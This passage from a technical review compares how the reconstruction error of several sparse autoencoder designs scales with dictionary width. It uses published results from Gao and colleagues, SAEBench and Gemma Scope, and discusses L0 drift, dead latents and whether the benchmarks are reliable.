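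The second figure comes from a small model at lower L0, so it is closer to a worst case for GPT-4 than an estimate. Still, the slope of the TopK curve at this L0 is only about 0.12, so even an error of 0.02 would be a sizeable part of any difference between designs.

Two other explanations, undertraining of the wide ReLU dictionaries and dead latents, look less likely. On GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues trained the ReLU dictionaries for eight passes over 6.4 billion tokens, and they used similar settings for GPT-4. In a separate sweep of learning rates, with widths from 2^11 to 2^16, every dictionary converged within 7.9 billion tokens. The baselines also had no more dead latents than the TopK dictionaries.

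If the measurements are right, the widening gap means that ReLU has a smaller exponent b or a higher irreducible error E than TopK, though we can't tell which from the plot. The simplest explanation, that they differ only in the constant A, doesn't fit, because both errors would then approach the same floor and their ratio would move toward 1 as width grew.

In a later note, Anthropic reran part of the comparison and confirmed that Gated and TopK SAEs perform significantly better than L1-trained ones, and about as well as each other. Anthropic plotted error against L0, so the results support the existence of the gap but don't show how it changes with width.

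### One architecture, many exponents

The most informative fit in the paper covers TopK alone. Gao and colleagues trained TopK dictionaries on GPT-4 at several widths and several values of k, and fitted all of them with one formula:

```
L(n,k) = exp(α + β_k ln k + β_n ln n + γ ln k ln n) + exp(ζ + η ln k)

α = −0.50   β_k = 0.26   β_n = −0.017   γ = −0.042
ζ = −1.32   η = −0.085
```

Grouping the terms in n gives the familiar power law with an irreducible error, except that all three of its parameters now depend on k:

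```
L(n,k) = A(k) × n^(−b(k)) + E(k)

A(k) = 0.61 × k^0.26
b(k) = 0.017 + 0.042 ln k
E(k) = 0.27 × k^(−0.085)
```

The slope on a log-log plot is again b(k) times the reducible share of the error. At 2^15 latents and k = 32, for example, the reducible error is 0.276 and the total error is 0.474, so the share is 58% and the slope is 0.58 × 0.163, or about 0.09. The table gives the same calculation for four values of k.

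| k | Exponent b(k) | Irreducible error E(k) | Total error at 2^15 latents | Slope of total error at 2^15 latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.163 | 0.199 | 0.474 | 0.094 |
| 64 | 0.192 | 0.188 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| 128 | 0.221 | 0.177 | 0.393 | 0.121 |
| 256 | 0.250 | 0.167 | 0.358 | 0.133 |

With the architecture unchanged, each doubling of k adds 0.029 to the exponent and about 0.013 to the measured slope. Gao and colleagues report this pattern without explaining it. A plausible reason is that when k is small, a latent for a rare feature can fire only by displacing another latent, so each new latent improves reconstruction less.

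Comparing exponents therefore requires equal L0. Someone who saw the k = 128 and k = 32 curves labeled as different designs would conclude that the k = 128 design scales better. It would also seem to need far fewer latents, since a k = 32 dictionary needs about 290,000, nearly nine times as many, to reach the error that k = 128 achieves with 2^15. A twofold difference in L0 is enough to change the slope by 0.013.

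The order of the slopes also depends on the width at which they are measured. If the law held out to 2^24 latents, far beyond the widths it was fitted on, the slope would be 0.054 at k = 32 and 0.052 at k = 128. The k = 128 curve starts out steeper, but by that width more of its reducible error has been removed.

There is reason to distrust that extrapolation, because the floor itself is uncertain. In the same figure as the joint law, Gao and colleagues fit the best error attainable with a training compute of C, measured as a fraction of GPT-4's own pretraining compute:

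```
L(C) = 0.09 + 0.056 × C^(−0.084)
```

Unlimited compute allows unlimited width, so the two fits should approach the same floor for the same k. The compute fit has a floor of 0.09, while the joint law's floor, E(k), is between 0.16 and 0.20 for k from 32 to 512. E(k) would fall to 0.09 only at a k of about 360,000. Gao and colleagues don't give the k behind the compute fit, but no reasonable value would make the two floors match.

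This uncertainty also affects the exponent. For k = 32 at 2^15 latents, replacing the floor of 0.199 with 0.09 while holding the total error and its slope fixed lowers the exponent from 0.163 to about 0.12. The slopes in the last column of the table are therefore safer to use than the exponents in the second column, at least for dictionaries of tens of thousands of latents.

The law applies only while k is small compared with the dimension of the activations. On GPT-2 small, whose residual stream has 768 dimensions, Gao and colleagues found that the trends bend at k = 512 and error becomes much less sensitive to width, so the steepening with k does not continue indefinitely. The dictionaries at k = 512 have many latents that fire on a large share of tokens, and resemble a list of the highest-variance directions more than a sparse code. This pattern begins at around k = 256.

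The exponent also depends on the size of the language model. Gao and colleagues trained TopK dictionaries at k = 32 on models that share GPT-4's architecture and training setup but differ in size. Larger models needed more latents to reach the same error, and their error fell more slowly as latents were added. An exponent measured on a small model is therefore likely to overestimate the benefit of a wider dictionary on a larger model of the same family, even with the same dictionary design and k.

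All these width curves describe dictionaries trained to convergence. The number of tokens needed to converge grows with width n, roughly as n^0.6 on GPT-2 small and n^0.65 on GPT-4. At the GPT-4 rate, a dictionary 16 times wider needs about six times as many tokens. Gao and colleagues could not train their 16-million-latent dictionary on enough tokens to converge and left it out of the width series, so the curves have no converged point near that size.

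### Shrinkage explains part of the gap

The L1 penalty on ReLU dictionaries shrinks their activations, which is an obvious possible explanation for their weakness. Gao and colleagues tested how much of the gap this shrinkage explains. They ran a trained encoder on each model activation to find the active latents. Keeping that set of latents and the decoder fixed, they then searched for the non-negative latent values that minimise the squared error.

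If shrinkage is present, the search should mostly raise the values. It did in the ReLU dictionaries, but in the TopK dictionaries the corrections were smaller and had no consistent direction. This procedure, called refinement, noticeably reduced the squared error and the loss increase for both designs but closed only part of the gap between them.

The remaining difference must come from the choice of active latents or the decoder directions, which refinement holds fixed. The L1 penalty could have affected both during training. Training with shrunken activations may change what the decoder learns, and a penalty on total activation favors latents that point directly at common inputs, as in the circle example of Michaud and colleagues. Refinement therefore measures the direct effect of shrunken values but leaves out any indirect effects of the L1 penalty.

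Gao and colleagues also found that, for a given L0, training a ReLU dictionary with a weak penalty and applying TopK or a threshold afterwards sometimes works better than training it with a penalty strong enough to give that L0 directly. Some of the ReLU dictionary's disadvantage therefore comes from the strong penalty, and part of it can be avoided without training a TopK dictionary.

These results don't show whether shrinkage affects the slope, because Gao and colleagues plot refined error against L0, not width. Shrinkage could flatten the ReLU curve if L0 rises with width under a constant penalty, as it did in the CLTs of Ameisen and colleagues. Holding L0 at 128 would then require a stronger penalty as width increases. The squared error from shrinkage grows with the square of the penalty weight, so shrinkage would add more error in wide dictionaries than in narrow ones. Refining the ReLU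 dictionaries at every width and plotting the curve again would test this. If the refined curve ran parallel to the TopK curve, shrinkage would explain the difference in slope, though not the whole difference in height.

### Why Anthropic's earlier exponents are not comparable

Two months before the TopK paper, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic had already applied scaling laws to ReLU dictionaries. They trained SAEs on the residual stream after the third layer of a four-layer transformer, varied the number of latents and the number of training steps, and held the other hyperparameters fixed. The compute of a run is proportional to the product of the two. For each compute budget they looked for the combination with the lowest training loss:

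```
loss = squared error + 5 × L1
```

An exponent fitted to this loss can't be compared with the exponents above, for three reasons. The first is that the loss combines squared error with an L1 term. Suppose the squared error falls as n^(−0.2) and makes up half the loss, while the L1 term stays constant. The loss then falls with a log-log slope of only 0.1. If extra latents instead reduce total activation without improving the reconstruction, the loss falls but the error does not. Michaud and colleagues also measured a loss with an L1 term in their artificial-manifold experiments, so their estimate of β has the same limitation.

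Second, L0 can vary even when the penalty weight is constant. Across three residual-stream dictionaries that Anthropic lists, each with 131,072 latents, L0 falls from 82 to 9 as the weight rises from 2 to 10. Width can also change L0, so the dictionaries on a constant-weight curve may differ in sparsity. Lindsey and colleagues warn that losses with different L1 coefficients are not comparable, although they saw qualitatively similar trends with other weightings and with L0 in place of L1.

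The third reason is that their curves show how error changes with compute, with width and training length chosen together, whereas the joint law of Gao and colleagues shows how it changes with width at convergence. The exponents for compute and width differ even for the same design and model. For TopK on GPT-4, error above the floor falls as compute to the power −0.084, and as width to a power between −0.16 and −0.25 for k from 32 to 256.

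Lindsey and colleagues wanted to decide how to allocate a training budget for one design, and their loss is a sensible choice for that purpose. It does not help determine whether ReLU has a smaller exponent than TopK.

### Switch SAEs start behind and catch up

A design can also differ from TopK in the opposite direction, with higher error at small widths and a steeper curve. *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders* (Mudide, Engels and colleagues, 2024) divides a large TopK dictionary into smaller ones called experts. A small router network assigns each activation vector a probability for every expert and sends the vector to the most probable one. Only that expert's encoder runs, so with 64 experts the encoder uses about 1/64 of the compute needed for a dense dictionary of the same total width.

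They trained both kinds on layer 8 of GPT-2 small at k = 32, with 8 and 64 experts. The plotted sizes run from about 10 million to 100 million parameters, or roughly 6,500 to 65,000 latents. With equal compute, the Switch SAEs did better than dense ones, and they often matched a dense dictionary while using around a tenth of the compute. They did worse when the number of latents was equal, and adding experts widened the gap. The gap shrank as the dictionaries grew, and Mudide and colleagues suggest that it may be imperceptible at large scale.

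Whether the exponents differ depends on which gap shrinks. The gap in error can shrink even if the designs differ only by a constant offset, since two designs with the same b and E approach the same floor. But if the ratio of latents needed for equal error shrinks, the Switch design must have a larger exponent or a lower floor. Mudide and colleagues describe the gap in both ways, which favours a real difference in steepness, but the evidence is thin because the widths span only a factor of ten.

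They attribute the deficit to duplication. Each vector goes to only one expert, so a feature that appears in many kinds of text needs a copy in several experts. In dictionaries with 24,576 latents, the share of decoder directions with a near-duplicate (a cosine similarity above 0.9) rose from essentially zero in dense TopK SAEs to between 5% and 10% in Switch SAEs. However, with the exponent of 0.26 that Gao and colleagues found on GPT-2 small, losing a tenth of the latents would raise the error by less than 3%. Milder forms of redundancy probably also raise the error, since the average similarity between neighbouring directions increased too.

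Duplication at a constant rate would only offset the Switch curve by a constant amount, so for the curve to catch up, duplicates have to become rarer as the experts grow. Mudide and colleagues measured duplication against the number of experts and against L0, but not against width, so this part of the explanation is still untested.

The runs in the Switch comparison lasted about 820 million tokens, while nearly every run in the learning-rate sweep of Gao and colleagues took longer than that to converge. The widest dictionaries in the Switch comparison may therefore not have reached their final error, although the batch sizes differ, so the token counts are only roughly comparable. The results also depend on the activations, since Switch SAEs worked well on the residual stream but less well on the outputs of MLP and attention blocks.

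### JumpReLU and BatchTopK

No sweep published by October 2026 appears to fit scaling curves that compare JumpReLU or BatchTopK with another design across three or more widths. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) covers the most designs: ReLU, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka BatchTopK, a variant in which nested parts of the dictionary must each reconstruct the input. But it covers only two widths, 16,384 and 65,536 latents, which are too few to fit a curve.

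JumpReLU has the same difficulty with L0 as ReLU. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) criticises the original JumpReLU evaluation for comparing dictionaries with significantly different L0. Rajamanoharan and colleagues had picked the runs closest to each target sparsity. Under the joint law for TopK, such a mismatch would affect slopes as well as errors.

JumpReLU and TopK each have their own width fit. Zaher and colleagues fitted JumpReLU layer by layer, covering 844 Gemma Scope dictionaries at 68 layers. Their exponent varies with the geometry of each layer's activations, so a JumpReLU exponent from one layer of Gemma and a TopK exponent from one layer of GPT-4 could differ for reasons unrelated to the activation function. The error measures also differ, since Zaher and colleagues divide by the squared length of each vector rather than by the variance.

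Koriagin and colleagues swept the width of BatchTopK autoencoders at an average L0 of 32, so their results can be compared with the joint law at k = 32. Over the widths they tested, error falls with a straight-line slope of 0.09 under the TopK law for GPT-4, close to the 0.10 of their best-trained dictionaries. Yet the fitted exponents, which are supposed to describe the design, differ by a factor of three, at 0.486 for the BatchTopK sweep and 0.163 for the TopK law.

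*Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) lists JumpReLU errors at three widths for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, which allow rough estimates of the slopes. The last two columns below are calculated from its figures for the first and last widths.

| L0 | Squared error, 2^12 latents | 2^14 latents | 2^16 latents | Slope by width | Slope by latents that fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 3.34 | 2.95 | 2.69 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
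| 36–38 | 2.62 | 2.30 | 2.15 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 68–75 | 1.98 | 1.85 | 1.71 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

At L0 values near 32, the slope is slightly lower than those for TopK and BatchTopK. However, many latents in the wide dictionaries are inactive. At an L0 of 19, 62% of the latents in the smallest dictionary fired on the evaluation data, compared with only 22% in the largest. The largest dictionary is 16 times as wide as the smallest but has fewer than six times as many active latents. Counting only active latents raises the slope to between 0.10 and 0.12.

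The slopes in this table do not increase with L0, although the TopK law predicts that they should. If anything, they decrease. Part of the decrease in the bottom row is an artefact of L0 falling from 75 to 70 as width grows. Correcting for that brings the slope to about 0.06, still below the top row's 0.08. The steepening with k may therefore be specific to TopK or to GPT-4, or the silent latents may obscure it here.

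In the same runs, the loss increase falls considerably faster with dictionary size than the squared error does, with slopes of about 0.15 in the first two rows and 0.10 in the third. For the same dictionaries, the slope differs more between these two error measures than the squared-error slope differs between TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU at similar L0.

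## Comparisons of autoencoders at a few fixed widths

Most of the evidence on JumpReLU comes from experiments that train several designs at one width and vary only the sparsity. These experiments measure the gap between designs at that width, but not how error changes with width. Results from different widths can't simply be joined into a curve, because the experiments rarely share a language model, training length or error measure. The best alternative is a set of dictionaries trained for a benchmark, which includes the same designs at three widths. The slopes computed from it below modestly support the claim by Gao and colleagues that error falls faster for TopK than for ReLU as width grows.

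### JumpReLU against Gated, TopK and BatchTopK

Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained JumpReLU, Gated and TopK SAEs with 131,000 latents on the residual stream, MLP output and attention output of Gemma 2 9B at layers 9, 20 and 31. Every run lasted 8 billion tokens, by which point the training curves had levelled off. Their main measure was loss increase, plotted against L0. JumpReLU consistently raised the loss less than Gated at the same L0, and it matched or slightly beat TopK.

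The baselines were reasonably strong. They included Gated SAEs trained with two different loss functions and TopK SAEs trained with the auxiliary loss that Gao and colleagues use to revive dead latents. Still, the published comparison covers only one language model and one width, so it cannot distinguish a small constant advantage for JumpReLU from one that appears only in very wide dictionaries.

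Bussmann and colleagues got less favourable results for JumpReLU at smaller widths. On layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with 12,288 latents, BatchTopK had lower squared error than JumpReLU and raised the loss less at all three sparsity levels they tried (about 16, 32 and 64 active latents). On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 latents, BatchTopK again had lower squared error at all three levels, but JumpReLU raised the loss less at 32 and 64.

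These two papers contradict each other less than their main findings suggest. Rajamanoharan and colleagues rank designs mainly by loss increase, and JumpReLU also does well on that measure in Bussmann and colleagues' Gemma results. The training lengths also differ, since Bussmann and colleagues stopped at one billion tokens, an eighth of the number used in the Gemma 2 9B comparison.

Bussmann and colleagues varied the width only for TopK and BatchTopK. They trained both on GPT-2 small with 3,072, 6,144, 12,288 and 24,576 latents at an L0 of 32, and BatchTopK did better on both measures at most of these widths. They do not say whether the gap grew or shrank with width. They left out JumpReLU because they could not hold its L0 fixed. In their introduction, they claim that BatchTopK reconstructs better than both TopK and JumpReLU "across various dictionary sizes", but they compared it with JumpReLU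 at only one width per language model.

Gemma Scope (2024) has the opposite limitation. It includes SAEs with up to a million latents on Gemma 2 2B and 9B, but they are all JumpReLU, so they can't be used to measure how the gap between designs changes with width.

### Three widths with the same designs

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained more than 200 SAEs for *SAEBench* to test whether better reconstruction makes dictionaries more useful. They compared seven designs, including ReLU, Gated, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka BatchTopK. The dictionaries had 4,096, 16,384 or 65,536 latents, and L0 ranged from 20 to about 1,000. The activations came from the residual stream at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 8 of Pythia-160M.

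Karvonen and colleagues report similar trends at all three widths, with clearer differences between designs at the larger ones. This could mean the gaps grow with width, but the remark is too general to show which designs have different slopes.

*Rational Sparse Autoencoder* replaces the activation function of a trained SAE with a trainable ratio of two polynomials, then fine-tunes the whole dictionary for about 20 million tokens at nearly the original L0. To show the improvement, it re-evaluates the ReLU, TopK and JumpReLU dictionaries from SAEBench alongside their rational versions on about four million tokens of web text, and lists their errors.

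The JumpReLU errors given earlier for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B (3.34, 2.95 and 2.69 at an L0 of 19, and the two rows below them) are actually from layer 8 of Pythia-160M. The Gemma errors are in a separate table and show a somewhat different pattern. The paper is also inconsistent about the Gemma dictionaries. An appendix mentions only the narrowest as released, although the table covers three widths and Karvonen and colleagues describe training all three.

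The slopes below are calculated from the errors at 2^12 and 2^16 latents. The left-hand column gives the nominal L0 of each group.

| Model and L0 group | ReLU | Rational, started from ReLU | TopK | JumpReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, 20 | – | – | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Pythia-160M, 40 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Pythia-160M, 80 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Pythia-160M, 160 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
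| Pythia-160M, 320 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.02 | −0.08 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 20 | – | – | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 40 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 80 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 160 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 320 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.10 |

These comparisons are not at equal L0. TopK's L0 is fixed, while that of the ReLU dictionaries rises with width, in some groups by more than half. Without adjusting for this, ReLU appears to scale at least as well as TopK on both models, the reverse of what Gao and colleagues found. The rational version started from ReLU seems to scale better than either.

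### Removing the drift in L0

The sparsest ReLU group on Pythia-160M shows the size of the problem. As the width rises from 2^12 to 2^14 to 2^16, the squared error (multiplied by 100) falls from 3.68 to 3.07 to 2.68, but L0 rises from 44 to 55 to 59. In the rational version the error falls from 2.75 to 2.26 to 1.87, and L0 rises from 45 to 53 to 60. The apparent exponents are

```
ReLU:      ln(3.68 / 2.68) / ln(16) = 0.114
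Rational:  ln(2.75 / 1.87) / ln(16) = 0.139
```

Part of each fall comes from the extra active latents. To remove that part, the error of the narrow dictionary has to be estimated at the L0 of the wide one. The 2^12 ReLU dictionaries have an error of 3.68 at an L0 of 44 and 3.04 at 79. A straight line between these points on a log-log plot gives 3.34 at 59, so the exponent becomes

```
ReLU at L0 = 59:  ln(3.34 / 2.68) / ln(16) = 0.08
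```

The same correction lowers the rational version's exponent to 0.09. Drift accounted for nearly a third of the apparent ReLU exponent, and correcting for it removes most of the difference between the two exponents. At matched L0, the ReLU error is higher than the rational version's by 38% at 2^12 latents, 37% at 2^14 and 42% at 2^16. A trainable activation function therefore seems to give ReLU dictionaries a roughly constant improvement over this range.

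The correction changes the comparison with TopK more. The next table repeats the comparison for other groups, interpolating between neighbouring TopK dictionaries where necessary. It omits groups with too few reported L0 values to interpolate.

| Model and common L0 | ReLU slope before correction | ReLU slope at equal L0 | TopK slope at that L0 | ReLU error above TopK at 2^12, 2^14, 2^16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
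| Pythia-160M, 59 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 56%, 68%, 70% |
| Pythia-160M, 160 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 77%, 94%, 97% |
| Gemma 2 2B, 127 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 27%, 33%, 36% |
| Gemma 2 2B, 293 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 41%, 44%, 42% |

At equal L0, TopK has a steeper slope in three of the four comparisons and about the same slope in the fourth. The direction matches the sweep by Gao and colleagues, which used different language models and a different training codebase. In those three comparisons, the slopes differ by 0.02 to 0.04. Over a 16-fold increase in width, a slope difference of 0.03 changes the ratio of the two errors by about 9%.

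Dead latents do not explain why ReLU is flatter. In the sparsest Pythia group, the share of latents that fired during evaluation fell from 75% to 67% for ReLU between the smallest and largest dictionaries, and from nearly 100% to 88% for TopK, a slightly larger proportional drop. ReLU has more dead latents at every width, but that mostly raises its offset.

However, most of the widening happens between 2^12 and 2^14 latents. Over the next fourfold increase in width, the gap grows by only two or three percentage points, and in the last row it shrinks slightly. If the two designs followed pure power laws with different exponents, the ratio of their errors would grow by the same factor with each fourfold increase. The data better fit a gap that widens at first and then levels off, though interpolation errors of one or two percent could hide further growth.

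The rational dictionaries also help separate the effect of the activation function from the rest of the ReLU design. At an L0 of about 59 on Pythia-160M, the version started from ReLU has an error 13% above TopK's at 2^12 latents and 19% above it at 2^16, compared with 56% and 70% for the original ReLU dictionaries. Short fine-tuning without the L1 penalty therefore removes about three quarters of the gap at both widths. Based on a control that keeps the activation function frozen, the paper attributes most of the improvement over ReLU to training that function. The latents learned under the L1 penalty could evidently support much lower error.

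Gao and colleagues' shrinkage experiment closed less of the gap than fine-tuning did, but it adjusted only the activation values for each token. Fine-tuning can also change which latents fire and what they add to the reconstruction. Neither experiment shows whether the small remaining difference in slope comes from directions learned under the L1 penalty or from the latents that stay dead.

### JumpReLU's flatter curve and its dead latents

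JumpReLU's error relative to TopK's also changes with width. On Gemma 2 2B, in the group with L0 values of 84 to 86, JumpReLU's squared error is about 2% below TopK's at 2^12 latents, equal at 2^14 and about 2% above at 2^16, after adjusting TopK to the same L0. The change is larger on Pythia-160M, where JumpReLU's error in the sparsest group is 7% above TopK's at the smallest width and 14% above at the largest. About two percentage points of the gap at each width are due to JumpReLU's lower L0, which is 19 compared with 20 for TopK.

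This looks like evidence for a smaller JumpReLU exponent, but the wide dictionaries contain many latents that never fired during evaluation:

| Sparsest group | JumpReLU latents that fire, 2^12 to 2^16 | TopK latents that fire, 2^12 to 2^16 | JumpReLU slope by firing latents | TopK slope by firing latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 62% to 22% | 100% to 90% | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 89% to 51% | 100% to 87% | 0.12 | 0.10 |

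When width is measured by the number of latents that fire, JumpReLU has a steeper slope than TopK in these groups. On Gemma, at an L0 of about 80, its slope is also slightly higher than TopK's (0.146 against 0.142), although it was lower by nominal width. This count has its own bias, because four million tokens are too few to catch very rare latents and a wide dictionary probably has more of them. Still, JumpReLU's flatter curve by nominal width may have little to do with how well the latents that fire reconstruct activations.

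Some of the wide JumpReLU runs clearly trained badly. In the group with a nominal L0 of 320 on Pythia-160M, the error rises from 0.56 to 0.69 as the dictionary grows 16 times wider. Part of the rise is due to L0 falling from 326 to 291. However, less than 9% of the latents in the widest dictionary ever fire. A wider dictionary can always match a narrower one by leaving the extra latents unused, so an increase in error at equal L0 must come from training.

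Rajamanoharan and colleagues, however, found few dead latents in JumpReLU dictionaries of 131,000 latents, twice the largest width in SAEBench, and those dictionaries matched or beat TopK. They counted a latent as dead if it fired on fewer than one in ten million tokens, which is a stricter test than not firing over four million tokens, so the percentages are not directly comparable. Even so, the result suggests that the training length and the treatment of inactive latents are more likely causes of the SAEBench curve than the JumpReLU function.

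JumpReLU and TopK compare differently on the two models when measured by loss increase. On Pythia-160M in the sparsest group, JumpReLU's loss increase is 11% above TopK's at 2^12 latents and 37% above it at 2^16, so this gap grows faster than the gap in squared error. On Gemma 2 2B, JumpReLU's loss increase is slightly lower than TopK's at the smallest width, and both are 0.25 at the largest. The Gemma losses are rounded to steps of 1/64 (about 0.016), which is too coarse to separate the designs in the denser groups, where the whole loss increase is only a few steps.

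### How much three widths can establish

The joint law of Gao and colleagues predicts a steeper slope when more latents are active. In the TopK rows for Gemma 2 2B, the slope rises from 0.09 at k = 20 to 0.14 at k = 160. This is about 0.017 per doubling of k, close to the 0.013 in their law for GPT-4. The slope does not rise further at k = 320.

On Pythia-160M, the TopK slope stays near 0.10 up to k = 160 and falls to 0.02 at k = 320. Its residual stream has only 768 dimensions, the same as GPT-2 small, where Gao and colleagues saw error become much less sensitive to width at very high k. Only a quarter of the latents fire in the widest Pythia dictionary at k = 320, so the exponent there is weak evidence of what a well-trained dictionary of that size could do. The JumpReLU slopes on Pythia do not increase, but this is no longer a reason to think that steepening is specific to GPT-4, because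 steepening also appears in another model when k is small compared with the number of dimensions.

These comparisons include too few widths to determine the exponent b. On Pythia-160M at k = 40, TopK's slope is 0.13 between the first two widths and 0.10 between the last two. Irreducible error or undertraining could cause this decrease, but three widths are too few to tell which. The average slope describes the range from 4,096 to 65,536 latents and shouldn't be used to predict the error at a million.

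Random variation between training runs also limits these comparisons, because each cell in the table comes from one dictionary trained with one random seed, the number that determines its starting weights and other random choices. A 1% change in the error at either end of the range shifts the slope by 0.004. The errors would have to change by a combined 5% to 11%, roughly, to create the ReLU–TopK slope differences of 0.02 to 0.04, which seems large for squared error. But the gaps in the crossover between JumpReLU and TopK on Gemma are only 2%, so repeating those runs with other seeds could easily change which design does better.

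A comparison at a few widths can thus establish a large offset with some confidence; for example, ReLU has a higher error than TopK in every matched comparison above, on both models. Such a comparison can also reveal a large difference in slope if L0 is equal and few latents are dead. It can't separate a small difference in exponent from the effects of irreducible error, incomplete training or, for the smallest gaps, chance.

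### Do other measures keep the same ranking?

In SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs reconstruct slightly worse than other recent designs but perform best on five of the eight measures, especially at an L0 between 40 and 200. They also report that the Matryoshka advantage in separating concepts grows with dictionary size. Comparing designs only by squared error would therefore rank Matryoshka SAEs too low at every width and miss this growing advantage.

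Matryoshka does well on feature absorption. Suppose a dictionary has one latent for words that begin with S and another for a particular word that begins with S. The second latent can also encode that the word begins with S, so that it fires alone instead of alongside the first. This lowers L0 without making reconstruction worse, but the general latent now has an unexplained exception. A wider dictionary has room for more specific latents, so absorption can happen more often. If it does, reconstruction can improve while the general latents become less reliable.

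Matryoshka SAEs lead on the following four tests. Sparse probing tests whether a few latents are enough to identify a known concept, such as the language of a text or a person's profession. RAVEL tests whether changing some latents alters one fact about an entity but not others, for example making the model place Paris in Japan without changing its answer about the language spoken there. The other two tests remove selected latents. Spurious Correlation Removal measures whether this removes an unwanted association from a classifier, and Targeted Probe Perturbation measures whether it damages the classifier for one concept but not the classifiers for others.

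Some of these scores are much less reliable than squared error. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) evaluated one Gemma Scope dictionary of 65,000 latents five times with different evaluation seeds. On Targeted Probe Perturbation with 50 latents removed, the average score was 0.094, and two single evaluations would have to differ by 0.083 for the difference to be statistically reliable. The required difference was 0.035 for sparse probing with one latent, 0.016 for automated interpretability, and 0.004 for a version of sparse probing with 113 datasets instead of five.

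Chanin then tracked four dictionaries during training, a BatchTopK and a Matryoshka dictionary at each of k = 50 and k = 100. When 500 latents were removed, the scores for Spurious Correlation Removal and Targeted Probe Perturbation fell as training progressed, which would imply that untrained dictionaries are better. On synthetic data with known features, the Spurious Correlation Removal score was negatively correlated with how well a dictionary had recovered the features when many latents were removed. Matryoshka's lead on these two tests is therefore weak evidence that its latents are better. Its leads on RAVEL and sparse probing are more credible, although Karvonen and colleagues concentrate on the one-latent probing score, which is among the noisier versions.

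The audit is directly relevant to comparisons that use a single seed. Chanin trained four Matryoshka variants with three seeds each and scored them on 34 metrics. Differences between the variants were distinguishable from chance on only seven metrics, four of which measured reconstruction. On several of the others, a different variant scored best with each seed. Rankings from different metrics were moderately correlated when the dictionaries were as different as BatchTopK and Matryoshka, with an average rank correlation of 0.44, compared with 0.08 among the similar variants.

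For ReLU, TopK and JumpReLU autoencoders, reconstruction error can differ greatly while scores on other measures stay nearly equal. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* reduced the squared error of a Pythia-160M ReLU dictionary with 2^14 latents and an L0 of about 160 by 35%, but average accuracy on eight classification tasks only went from 93.69% to 93.71%. This result provides no evidence that lower error made more information available. However, the classifiers could use every latent, so the test would not have detected a concept that moved from one latent to many.

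People also gave JumpReLU, Gated and TopK latents similar ratings for interpretability. Rajamanoharan and colleagues had five raters judge 405 latents from 81 dictionaries without knowing which design each came from. In a larger automated test, with a thousand latents from each of 154 dictionaries, the differences between designs were small compared with the variation within each. Both tests used a single width, so they don't show whether the designs would remain equally interpretable as dictionaries grow.

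Karvonen and colleagues note that many benchmark scores depend strongly on sparsity, and they recommend testing each design over a range of L0 values. This also matters when comparing widths, because if a ReLU dictionary's L0 rises from 44 to 59 as it grows, the rise in L0 alone may change its probing or absorption score. So far, the growing Matryoshka advantage is the main reported case in which a ranking on these measures changes with width. The audit did not cover absorption or repeat the comparison at several widths with several seeds.

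## Training ablations that test where slope differences come from

In most of the SAEBench comparisons at equal L0, TopK's exponent is 0.02 to 0.04 larger than ReLU's. The activation function may not be the cause, because a 5% bias in the error at one end of a tenfold sweep is enough to create a 0.02 gap. Dead latents and short training runs could each produce such a bias, since both tend to harm wide dictionaries more than narrow ones. A fixed sparsity penalty can also change the slope, because L0 changes with width.

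### How dead latents flatten a curve

Suppose that a fraction a(n) of the latents is alive, and that a dictionary with dead latents is exactly as good as a smaller one without any. Its error then depends on the number of live latents:

```
error = A × (a(n) × n)^(−b)
apparent exponent = b × (1 + d ln a / d ln n)
```

If a(n) is the same at every width, however low, only the offset changes. If a(n) falls as the dictionary grows, the curve gets flatter. For example, let the live fraction fall from 0.9 to 0.35 while the width grows 34-fold:

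```
ln(0.35 / 0.9) / ln(34) = −0.27
0.16 × (1 − 0.27) = 0.12
```

A true exponent of 0.16 then looks like 0.12.

Losses of this size do occur. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) trained ReLU dictionaries of three sizes on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Width | Dead latents | Live latents |
|---|---|---|
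| 1,048,576 | about 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | about 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | about 65% | 11.7 million |

The largest dictionary is 32 times as wide as the smallest but has only 11 times as many live latents. Between each pair of neighbouring sizes, the live fraction falls with dictionary size n as about n^(−0.30), so a true exponent of 0.16 would appear as 0.11. This only estimates the bias. Templeton and colleagues report that all three dictionaries explain at least 65% of the variance, but don't give the error for each size.

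The correction is also rough because it depends on the definition of a dead latent. Templeton and colleagues counted latents as dead if they didn't fire in a sample of 10 million tokens, but some of these may just fire very rarely. However, because just under 300 latents are active per token, the average latent in the largest dictionary would fire almost 90 times in such a sample. Most of the 65% that never fired are therefore probably dead or close to it.

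### The same design with and without remedies

Templeton and colleagues expected that better training could reduce the number of dead latents, and an ablation by Gao and colleagues supports this. Gao and colleagues trained TopK dictionaries with 2 million latents and k = 32 on GPT-2 small. Without any measures to reduce dead latents, up to 90% of the latents died.

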